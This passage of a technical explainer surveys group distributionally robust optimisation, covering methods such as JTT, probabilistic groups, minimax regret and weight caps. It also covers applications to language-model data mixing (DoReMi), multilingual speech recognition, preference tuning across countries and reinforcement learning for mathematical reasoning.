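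Group DRO can therefore tolerate some error in the groups. The experiment introduced the proxy and 16 times as many groups together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the 7.8-point loss. The strongly penalised ERM network is also a weak baseline, since Idrissi and colleagues' tuned ERM network scored 79.7%, slightly more than group DRO with the imperfect groups.

A proxy can also fail completely. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, call a partition *imperfect* if no mixture of its groups gives the balanced data that would remove the shortcut. Translated into birds and backgrounds, their example has two groups of equal size:

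| | Share of group 1 | Share of group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 25% | 50% |
| Waterbird on land | 25% | 0% |
| Landbird on water | 0% | 25% |
| Waterbird on water | 50% | 25% |

The background predicts the right label for 75% of the pictures in each group, so it is also right for 75% of any mixture of the two. Giving group 2 more weight increases the influence of landbirds on water, where the shortcut fails, but also of landbirds on land, where it works. Weighting individual pictures would solve the problem, because if each mismatched picture counted three times, the background would be right only half the time.

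Zhou and colleagues therefore propose *group-conditional DRO*, which weights both the groups and the examples within each group. They report that it did significantly better than ERM and group DRO under various partitions of data on faces, sentence pairs and toxic comments. But an adversary that can choose individual examples may choose mislabelled ones, which is why group DRO restricts the adversary to whole groups.

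Even a correct list of groups doesn't protect against changes within a group. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, allow for such changes by putting a Wasserstein ball around each group's distribution. Their algorithm changes each training example in small steps to increase its loss minus a penalty for how far the example has moved. It then computes the group losses on the changed examples and updates the group weights and the model in the usual way. They tested it with a small network on financial data. The method needs several more gradient calculations per example, and the user has to choose the size of the penalty.

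### Training with few or no group labels

Some information about the groups is always necessary. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the link between a data source, such as a hospital, and the label changes after training. They point out that no method can identify such a change if the source is entirely hidden and nothing in the data serves as a proxy for it. Methods that work without group labels rely on an assumption instead, often that a network trained with ERM will make most of its mistakes on the small groups.

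Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use this assumption in a method with two stages, known as JTT:

1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of steps and list the training examples it gets wrong.
2. Train another network with ERM on a dataset that contains each listed example λ times and every other example once.

The first stage has to be short because a network that fits all the training data makes no mistakes on it, so the list would be empty. On Waterbirds, a first network that used only the background would get exactly the 240 mismatched pictures wrong. With λ = 19, those 240 would have about as much total influence as the other 4,555. The 56 waterbirds on land would still have less total influence than the 184 landbirds on water.

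Across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ERM, closing about 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. It lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. JTT also did much better than a method that reselects the highest-loss examples at every step.

Liu and colleagues still used a group-labelled validation set to choose their settings, including λ and the length of the first stage. They found these labels essential, as Idrissi and colleagues did for other methods.

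Somebody who has such labels can also use them to estimate the missing ones. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, train a separate classifier on the labelled examples to predict the attribute, such as the background. They then use its probabilities for the training data instead of assigning each example to one group. For a photo of a landbird on a lake shore, the classifier might give land a probability of 0.7 and water 0.3. The photo's loss then counts with weight 0.7 towards landbirds on land and 0.3 towards landbirds on water. Each group's average loss is the weighted average of its examples' losses. The rest of the objective is the same as in group DRO with the adjustment for group size.

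On CelebA, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.4% with group labels for 5% of the validation set, or 988 pictures. Group DRO reached 88.7% with labels for all 182,637 training and validation pictures. The difference is within the variation between runs, so the method's main advantage is that it needs about 185 times fewer labels. On Waterbirds, where 5% of the validation set is only about 60 pictures, the method reached 89.2%, compared with 90.7% for group DRO. These are favourable cases, since gender and background are probably easy to learn from a few examples.

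### Discovering the groups

Two recent methods don't use group labels even for validation. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for examples that lie in the wrong place among a trained network's features. Suppose the bird feature is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and the background feature is 2 for water and −2 for land. If 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background, the average waterbird is at (1, 1.8) and the average landbird at (−1, −1.8). A waterbird on land is at (1, −2), which is closer to the average landbird than to the average waterbird, so its position identifies it as a member of a small group.

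The method averages the centres of the two groups it finds in each class, which gives (1, 0) for waterbirds. It then learns to rescale the features so that examples move towards these balanced centres, and it trains a new last layer. In this example, the background feature has to be at least 1.05 times as strong as the bird feature for the method to find the groups. If only 60% of the backgrounds matched, this minimum would rise to 2.24. Li and colleagues acknowledge that weaker shortcuts may limit the method.

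*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) uses classification mistakes to build a tree. Correctly classified examples go to an "easy" branch and misclassified ones to a "hard" branch, each with its own small classifier. The network can be divided again in the same way, and it keeps its branches after training, so a user can see which one produced a prediction. On Waterbirds, the hard landbird branch received 82% of the landbirds on water.

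They also calculate how well mistakes identify the small groups, which matters for JTT too. Suppose 95% of the backgrounds match and the first network's answer agrees with the background except in a fraction ε of each group. The share of mismatched pictures among its mistakes is then

**0.05(1 − ε) / [0.05(1 − ε) + 0.95ε].**

Minority-group pictures make up 72% of the list when ε = 0.02 but only 32% when ε = 0.1, so a first network that has learned a little about the birds can produce a list of mostly ordinary pictures.

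The table compares worst-group accuracies in per cent. The figures for JTT, probabilistic groups and group DRO come from Ghosal and Li.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, tuned by Idrissi and colleagues | Validation | 85.5 | 79.7 |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Probabilistic groups | Validation | 91.0 | 90.0 |
| Li and colleagues | None | 91.1 | 84.3 |
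| Garg and colleagues | None | 88.0 | 86.1 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7 | 88.7 |

(Li and colleagues' own comparison lists JTT as needing no validation labels, which contradicts the paper that introduced it.)

JTT's advantage over well-tuned ERM is small on these two datasets, and both methods use the same labels. The results without any labels are more impressive, but Waterbirds and CelebA have strong, familiar shortcuts. On MultiNLI, Li and colleagues' method scored 73.1%, compared with 77.7% for group DRO. On chest X-rays, it scored 70.2%, well above ERM's 31.2% but below group DRO's 74.5%.

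Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) tested such methods under harder conditions in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*. They trained more than 5,000 models and tuned every method on group-labelled validation data. One of their datasets has four classes and 16 groups, and comes in two versions. The network learns the shortcut quickly in one version and more slowly in the other, but still before the true features of the classes.

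JTT's worst-group accuracy was 63.5% with the fast shortcut and 55.8% with the slow one. Balancing the true groups gave 64.4% and 69.9%, so the slow shortcut wasn't harder for every method. Joshi and colleagues conclude that methods that infer groups struggle when the network learns the shortcut late. This fits two of the three such methods they tested, but the third, EIIL, scored 64.4% with the fast shortcut and 65.9% with the slow one. They also found that all the methods, including those with true group labels, struggled more when there were more groups or classes.

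### Groups that no model can fit well

Correct group labels don't help much if one group's class labels are unreliable. Suppose there are two classes and a random fifth of the class labels in one group are wrong. Unless the classifier memorises the errors, its average cross-entropy on that group can't go below about 0.50, while the loss on a clean group can approach zero. The noisy group can then have the highest loss whatever the model does, and the adversary keeps moving weight onto it.

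In the two-group example, group B had an unavoidable loss, or *floor*, of 0.5, and the minimax solution was t = 0.75. If the floor were 2, B would have the higher loss for every t between 0 and 1. The solution would then be t = 1, which is the best prediction for B but gives A its highest loss in that range. Group A's loss would rise from 0.5625 to 1 even though only B's floor had changed.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes minimising the largest *excess loss* instead. A group's excess loss is its loss minus the lowest loss that any allowed model can reach on that group. In the two-group example, the excess losses are t² for A and (t − 1)² for B, so the solution is t = 0.5 whatever the floor.

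This method needs only one floor per group, even though it protects against every mixture. No model can have a lower loss on a mixture than the weighted average of the group floors. A model's excess loss on a mixture therefore can't exceed its largest excess loss on any single group.

Agarwal and Zhang show the advantage with two distributions. One always gives the value 0.1, and the other gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model must predict the same value for both, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error.

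| Prediction | Loss on the constant | Loss on the coin toss | Largest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the highest raw loss selects 0.6, because that value slightly reduces the loss on the noisy coin toss. Minimising the largest excess loss selects 0.3, which is much better for the constant and almost as good for the coin toss.

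Another of their examples favours the raw loss. Suppose three models have the following losses on two groups:

| Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Largest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 |

The excess-loss rule selects Y over Z, although Y's loss is 0.5 higher on group 2 and only 0.01 lower on group 1. This happens because the excess loss on group 1 is measured against model X, which is very bad for group 2. Minimising the highest raw loss selects Z, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice.

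Minimising the worst excess loss no longer guarantees the lowest worst-group loss. In the two-group example, B's loss is 0.75 at t = 0.5, compared with 0.5625 at the usual minimax solution. The higher loss may be acceptable if B's floor comes only from noise in the labels, but not if the errors harm the people in group B.

The floors are also hard to estimate. One way is to train a separate model for each group, but 56 pictures of waterbirds on land are not enough for a reliable estimate. An overparameterised network can reach zero training loss on every group, including noisy ones, so subtracting the lowest training loss would change nothing. The estimates would have to come from held-out data or from models that can't memorise.

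### Calibration, caps and penalties

Subtracting a floor is one way to prevent a single group from dominating the maximum. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, describe a general version with a *calibration term* r_g for each group:

**min over θ of max over g of [L_g(θ) − r_g].**

For excess loss, r_g is the group's floor. The adjustment for group size also has this form, with r_g = −C/√n_g.

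In the two-group example, subtracting r from B's loss moves the solution to t = 0.75 − r/2. Setting r = 0.5 gives the excess-loss solution, and r = 1.3 gives t = 0.1, the same as ERM. The choice of calibration terms can therefore determine the result almost completely. Słowik and Bottou say that much of the original problem is hidden in this choice, and that the right values are hard to set and depend on the application.

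Capping the group weights limits a noisy group's influence without requiring an estimate of the lowest loss that group can reach. When groups differ so much that one outlier could dominate the maximum loss, Zhang and colleagues recommend capping each weight at 1/k, which amounts to minimising the average of the k highest group losses.

Suppose one model has losses of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.10 on three groups and another has 0.72, 0.30 and 0.20. Group DRO selects the first model because its highest loss is 0.02 lower. With k = 2, the two highest losses are averaged, giving 0.65 and 0.51, so the second model is selected. The user has to choose k larger than the number of outlier groups, or those groups could still receive all the weight. The cap also applies to a small group whose loss could be reduced with more weight, so it weakens the protection that group DRO is meant to provide.

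A softer alternative is to penalise the adversary for moving away from equal weights. With the relative entropy as the penalty, the adversary maximises

**q₁L₁ + … + q_mL_m − (1/λ)[q₁ log(mq₁) + … + q_m log(mq_m)].**

The best weights are proportional to exp(λL_g), and substituting them gives the smooth version of the maximum that Rigobon proposed. These weights depend on the current losses, not the accumulated ones. With λ = 1, a group whose loss is always 0.5 higher than another's gets 1.65 times the other's weight throughout training, whereas in ordinary group DRO this ratio would keep growing.

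The next table shows how each method responds when group B's floor rises from 0.5 to 2.

| Method | Best t, floor of 0.5 | Best t, floor of 2 | Loss on A, floor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest loss | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest excess loss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Weights capped at 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Entropy penalty, λ = 1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The penalty reduces the effect of the noise but doesn't limit it, because t still approaches 1 as the floor rises. A smaller λ would reduce the effect further but bring the method closer to training with equal weights.

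### Whether the worst group should decide everything

A more basic objection to the max-min rule is that it ignores the losses of every group except the worst. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.50 on one group and 0.10 on nine others, while another has a loss of 0.49 on all ten. Group DRO selects the second model, which lowers the loss on one group by 0.01 but raises it on the other nine by 0.39.

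One reply is that the objective does what the user asked for. If the model might face any mix of the groups, it might face only the worst one, and then a loss of 0.49 is better than 0.50. A user who finds that mix implausible can rule it out by capping the group weights. The benchmarks also suggest that such extreme trade-offs aren't typical. On Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, regularised group DRO usually lowered average accuracy by one to four points relative to standard ERM.

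Another reply is to use the losses of the other groups to choose between models that are equally good for the worst group. *Lexicographic minimax* first minimises the highest group loss, then the second highest, and so on. Soma and colleagues include it in a family of objectives that take a weighted sum of the group losses. The losses are sorted from highest to lowest, and the weights never increase along the list. Group DRO puts all the weight on the first loss, while averaging over the k worst groups spreads it equally across the first k. Lexicographic minimax corresponds to weights that fall very steeply.

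This helps if a noisy group has exactly the same loss under every model, because the next-worst group then determines the choice. It doesn't help in the example with ten groups, because the worst group's loss differs by 0.01 between models and that small difference still determines the choice.

The reply about uncertain mixes is convincing for birds and backgrounds, but weaker when the groups are people who will all use the same system in known proportions. The nine groups' losses are then certain, so accepting them for a gain of 0.01 needs a moral argument.

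## Group DRO in training language and speech models

A language model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss is the usual cross-entropy, with the token that actually came next as the correct class. This loss can't reach zero on new text, because most sentences could continue in several ways. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, a model typically sees most of its text about once, so it has little chance to memorise it. Its training loss stays close to its test loss, and group weights keep their effect without a strong penalty or early stopping. (Memorisation can return if the weights make the model repeat a small source many times.)

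The main problem is that the lowest possible loss differs between kinds of text. If news is less predictable than restaurant reviews, for example, an adversary that selects for the highest loss may choose news even when the model can improve only on reviews.

In 2019, Oren and colleagues found that adding news to a language model's training text made it worse at predicting Yelp reviews. They measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 32 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words. A model trained on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews, but adding enough news to make up 90% of the training text raised it to 43.

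Oren and colleagues used ten topics, which an algorithm had found in the text, as their groups. They adjusted each topic's loss by subtracting the loss of a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. A bigram model predicts poorly, but this doesn't matter if its loss is too high by the same amount for every topic, because only the differences between topics matter. With this correction, worst-case training lowered perplexity on the reviews, the minority in the data, by 5.5 points. Without it, they found that training concentrated almost entirely on news.

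### DoReMi: using group DRO to choose the training data

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to decide how much text from each source a large model should train on. Their groups were the 22 sources, or domains, of the Pile, a public collection of text that includes web pages, Wikipedia, computer code and scientific papers. The method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture of domains.
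2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO. The adversary compares the domains by excess loss, meaning the proxy's loss minus the reference model's.
3. Average the domain weights over the whole of the second run, discard the proxy, and train the large model in the ordinary way on text drawn in those proportions.

In the second step, each example is equally likely to come from any domain, and the weights change by the usual exponential update. Because the update needs non-negative losses, the researchers set negative excess losses to zero for each token before averaging. This can raise the average. If the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher than the reference model's on one token and 0.5 lower on the next, the average excess loss becomes 0.25 instead of zero.

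The third step relies on fixed weights being good enough, which isn't guaranteed for a neural network, especially when the weights were found with a much smaller network.

The new mixture still raised the large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks by 6.5 percentage points, and the model matched the accuracy of one trained on the default mixture in 2.6 times fewer steps. The small models had 280 million parameters and the large one 8 billion, and choosing the mixture took 8% as much computation as training the large model. The table gives losses per token on held-out text.

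| Model size | Training | Worst domain | Average of domains | Domains better than default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | Default mixture | 2.39 | 2.32 | |
| | DoReMi mixture | 2.19 | 2.13 | 22 |
| | Group DRO directly | 2.33 | 2.27 | 19 |
| 1 billion | Default mixture | 1.94 | 1.87 | |
| | DoReMi mixture | 1.92 | 1.83 | 19 |
| | Group DRO directly | 2.11 | 2.02 | 0 |
| 8 billion | Default mixture | 1.71 | 1.64 | |
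| | DoReMi mixture | 1.46 | 1.40 | 22 |

Training on the DoReMi mixture improved both worst-domain and average performance at every model size. However, the billion-parameter proxy model, which was trained directly with group DRO, did worse than the ordinary model in all 22 domains. Xie and colleagues suggest that multiplying losses by weights works less well than drawing more text from the domains with high weights.

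The domain weights are hard to interpret. General web pages (a domain called Pile-CC) went from 11% of the mixture to 61%, while arXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%, yet the large model improved on arXiv papers. Xie and colleagues hypothesise that very predictable and very unpredictable domains need few examples, and that training on the domains in between helps with both. When they used a billion-parameter proxy instead, most of the increase went to a different collection of web pages. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on that mixture had a loss of 1.58 in its worst domain, which was worse than the result with the small proxy.

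### Later tests of DoReMi

Other researchers have had mixed results. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources from SlimPajama, another public collection. They compared DoReMi with mixing the sources equally, which needs no extra training runs. DoReMi had lower average perplexity on three combinations and higher on the other three. On the combination of web pages, code and Wikipedia, its average perplexity was 6.9 points higher than the 41.6 from equal mixing.

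This comparison doesn't include results for the worst source, which DoReMi's adversary targets, but it is still a fair test of the claim that the method improves models across the board. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that DoReMi's update in effect assumes that training on a source lowers the loss only on that source, whereas training on web pages, for example, may also help with Wikipedia. In their experiments, methods whose assumptions matched the measured effects more closely tended to do better, though the relationship was only moderate.

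Two studies from 2026 are somewhat more favourable. In *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*, DoReMi reached a perplexity of 3.30 on SlimPajama, compared with 4.13 for equal mixing, but a simpler method that adjusted the weights according to current losses reached 3.10. In *DataFlex*, with 30 billion tokens of training text, DoReMi improved on SlimPajama's natural proportions in both overall perplexity and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. But its MMLU score was 25.97%, and guessing among the four options gives 25%, so the MMLU result is weak evidence about which mixture is better.

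The stability of the search and the computation it takes are also concerns. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that DoReMi's weights oscillated during training and that its search took over 87 times as much computation as the paper's own method. That method gave Wikipedia 31% of the mixture, while DoReMi gave it 7%. *RegMix* (2024), which predicts good mixtures from many small training runs, put 87% on Pile-CC. Because these mixtures differ so much, it is unlikely that any of the methods has found the one right mixture.

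*Olmix* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, points out that most mixing methods assume a fixed list of data sources, but developers keep adding, removing and revising sources while they build a model. Each change would in principle require a new DoReMi search.

### Speech recognition across languages

In speech recognition, the length of a recording can affect its loss more than the quality of the transcript does. The recognisers in *CTC-DRO* output a letter or a blank for each short slice of audio, and many sequences of these outputs can give the same transcript. Their CTC loss is minus the logarithm of the total probability of those sequences. Each sequence's probability is a product with one factor per slice, so a longer recording usually has a higher loss even if the transcript is accurate.

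The groups in this study were languages. Spanish had many long recordings, so ordinary group DRO gave it a large weight, although it was among the languages the model recognised best. Dividing each loss by the length of the recording or transcript did not fix this, because the losses also depended on the language and the recording conditions. The researchers thought subtracting a reference loss would take too many resources, so they made two other changes.

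The first was to compare batches with about the same total duration of audio, roughly 50 seconds, and to add up the losses in each batch. The second was to divide a group's loss by its current weight plus a constant α in the weight update:

**multiply q_g by exp(η_q L_g/(q_g + α)), then rescale.**

If α is 0.1, a group with a weight of 0.5 has its loss divided by 0.6, and a group with a weight of 0.1 has its loss divided by 0.2. For the same loss, the second group's exponent is three times as large. With constant losses, the weights settle where L_g/(q_g + α) is equal for all groups that still have weight. For two groups with losses of 3 and 1, this gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2, whereas ordinary group DRO would move all the weight to the first group. A large α restores the ordinary behaviour, and with these two losses the first group takes all the weight once α reaches 0.5.

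The researchers tested two pretrained speech models on five sets of six languages, with an hour of training audio per language, and repeated the tests on two of the sets with more audio. This gave 14 settings. Compared with ordinary training, CTC-DRO lowered the worst language's character error rate in all 14 settings and the average error rate in 13. Plain group DRO raised the worst language's error rate in 7 settings and the average in all 14.

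The largest improvement was from 97.2% to 51.4%, and the smallest was only from 33.2% to 32.2%. The next table shows the worst language's error rate for the set in which the researchers tested each change separately. (Error rates can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert characters that nobody said.)

| Training | MMS model | XLS-R model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.0 | 114.8 |
| Plain group DRO | 62.2 | 92.9 |
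| CTC-DRO | 57.5 | 71.5 |
| CTC-DRO without equal durations | 84.6 | 115.2 |
| CTC-DRO without the new update | 102.1 | 194.2 |

Using equal durations without the new update did worse than plain group DRO, possibly because adding up the losses in a batch gives a much larger total, so the weights change more at each step. The new update is therefore the more important change, but the two work best together. Even with both, the error rate of 57.5% is too high for most uses.

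The researchers trained these models on the same audio 40 times, so the argument about text seen only once doesn't apply. They limited any overfitting by using separate development data to choose checkpoints.

### Preferences of different groups of people

Developers often fine-tune a language model on pairs of answers for which people have chosen the one they prefer. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) divided such data by which group of people gave the preferences and minimised the highest group loss.

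Let h be the change in the log probability of the preferred answer since fine-tuning began, minus the change for the rejected answer. One version of the method uses the loss −log σ(βh), where σ converts a number into a probability and β is a setting. This loss keeps falling as h grows. The other version uses (h − 1/(2β))², which is lowest at h = 1/(2β) and so discourages extreme probabilities. Both versions compare the groups' losses without subtracting a reference loss for each group.

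Unlike the bird classifiers, these models receive the group label as part of the input. A model can then give different answers to people from different countries, which reduces the conflict between groups. However, it also needs the group label whenever somebody uses it.

The main experiment used the model Gemma-2B and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the preferred answer was the most common one in that country, and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. Over five runs, the squared-loss version improved both the loss and the accuracy of the worst-off country compared with the same training without an adversary. Ramesh and colleagues show these results in charts and give few exact numbers.

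That comparison doesn't separate the adversary's contribution from the effect of balancing the countries, but the researchers' simulations with two artificial groups do. When the groups differed only in size, weighting by the inverse of group size came fairly close to matching the worst-case method. When they were equal in size but one was harder to learn, inverse-size weights changed nothing, while the worst-case method still helped. The researchers expect little benefit from the worst-case method when groups are balanced and about equally difficult.

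### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Developers train models to solve mathematical problems by having them generate answers, checking the answers automatically and making the correct ones more likely. A common algorithm for this is GRPO, short for *group relative policy optimisation*. Its "group" is a set of several answers to the same prompt and has nothing to do with the groups in group DRO. (Ramesh and colleagues also abbreviate their preference method to GRPO, which is a third thing.)

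GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the average reward for that prompt from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the correct answer scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

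Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined this algorithm with group DRO in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They divided the prompts into ten groups by the model's current pass rate, the share of recent checks in which at least one of eight answers was correct. This grouping doesn't require anyone to label the prompts. A prompt moves to another group as the model gets better at it, but only after its pass rate crosses the boundary by some margin, so that noise doesn't keep moving it back and forth.

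The first method, Prompt-GDRO, reweights groups of prompts using a bandit-style adversary based on that of Soma and colleagues. For each group, it keeps a moving average of the GRPO loss per prompt, so common groups don't gain weight just by having more prompts. It then multiplies the answers' scores by the exponential of a step size times that average, up to a cap. Old losses fade from the average, so the weights approximate a smooth maximum of the current group losses and don't grow without limit.

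This loss may not measure difficulty, because the scores for one prompt always sum to zero. Before the model changes, the average GRPO loss on fresh answers therefore contains only a penalty for moving away from the starting model, whatever share of the answers is correct. Later in training, the adversary put most weight on groups with pass rates between 60% and 90%, not on the prompts the model almost never solved. This may be sensible, since a prompt with only wrong answers gives GRPO no learning signal, but it differs from applying the max-min rule to pass rates.

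The second method, Rollout-GDRO, changes how many answers the model generates for each prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The budget is an average of four answers per prompt, but some groups get more and others fewer. Panaganti and colleagues call this method an adversary too, although its objective is to raise the model's performance within the budget.

The analysis assumes that the noise in a group's gradient is v_b/n_b, where n_b is the number of answers per prompt and v_b measures how variable the group is. The best n_b is then proportional to the square root of v_b. For example, if two equally common groups have variabilities of 1 and 9 and the average is fixed at four answers per prompt, the best split is two for the first group and six for the second. This lowers the average noise to 1.0, from 1.25 when both groups get four.

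Because v_b is unknown during training, the method uses a separate bandit algorithm to learn which numbers of answers work well for each group. It also applies a penalty for every answer, which rises when the model generates more answers than the budget allows and falls when it generates fewer. At each step, the method picks the most promising combination of these numbers that meets the budget exactly.

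The researchers trained three Qwen3-Base models on about 14,000 mathematical problems. The table gives *pass@8*, the percentage of test problems that a model answered correctly in at least one of eight attempts. The relative gain over GRPO is in brackets.

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.74 | 55.68 (+9.74%) | 56.14 (+10.64%) |
| 4 billion | 56.31 | 63.70 (+13.13%) | 62.27 (+10.59%) |
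| 8 billion | 62.04 | 67.60 (+8.96%) | 67.75 (+9.20%) |

The largest relative gains, 13.13% and 10.64%, are 7.4 and 5.4 percentage points. The gains are substantial and consistent across model sizes, though each figure comes from the best checkpoint of its run. They are also averages over benchmarks, so they don't show whether the worst group improved. A smaller study on the MATH benchmark measured the worst group's accuracy with a single answer, which was 33.9% with GRPO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. A simpler version of group DRO reached 37.7%, but its weights collapsed onto about 12 groups, compared with about 24 for Prompt-GDRO.

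Panaganti and colleagues tested the two methods only separately. Both methods keep the average number of generated answers the same but add some bookkeeping. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the stage that computes the scores took 0.36 seconds per step with Prompt-GDRO and 0.45 with Rollout-GDRO, compared with 0.04 for GRPO.

Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, treat each task as a group. The tasks include arithmetic puzzles, logic puzzles and finding the rule behind a set of examples. The GRPO loss can be zero both for a task the model always solves and for one it never solves, so they compare the tasks' average rewards instead of their losses.

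When the weights depended only on which task had the lowest reward, nearly all the weight went to one task until another became worse, and the arithmetic puzzles got almost none for long periods. The method therefore also accounts for how fast each task is improving, so a weak task gets less extra weight if it is already improving quickly.

They also had to make sure the weights took effect. Suppose two tasks have equal weights, but 80% of the prompts in the first and 20% in the second give no learning signal. The first task then supplies only a fifth of the useful prompts. Their method draws extra prompts from tasks like the first until each task's share of the useful prompts matches its weight.

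With nine tasks and a 3-billion-parameter model, the strictest setting raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 points over GRPO and by 6 points over DAPO, a variant of GRPO that replaces prompts that give no learning signal. Giving the lowest reward more influence raised accuracy on the worst task but reduced average accuracy. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a mixture of mathematics, science questions and rule-finding, accuracy on the worst task was 12.6 points higher than with DAPO.
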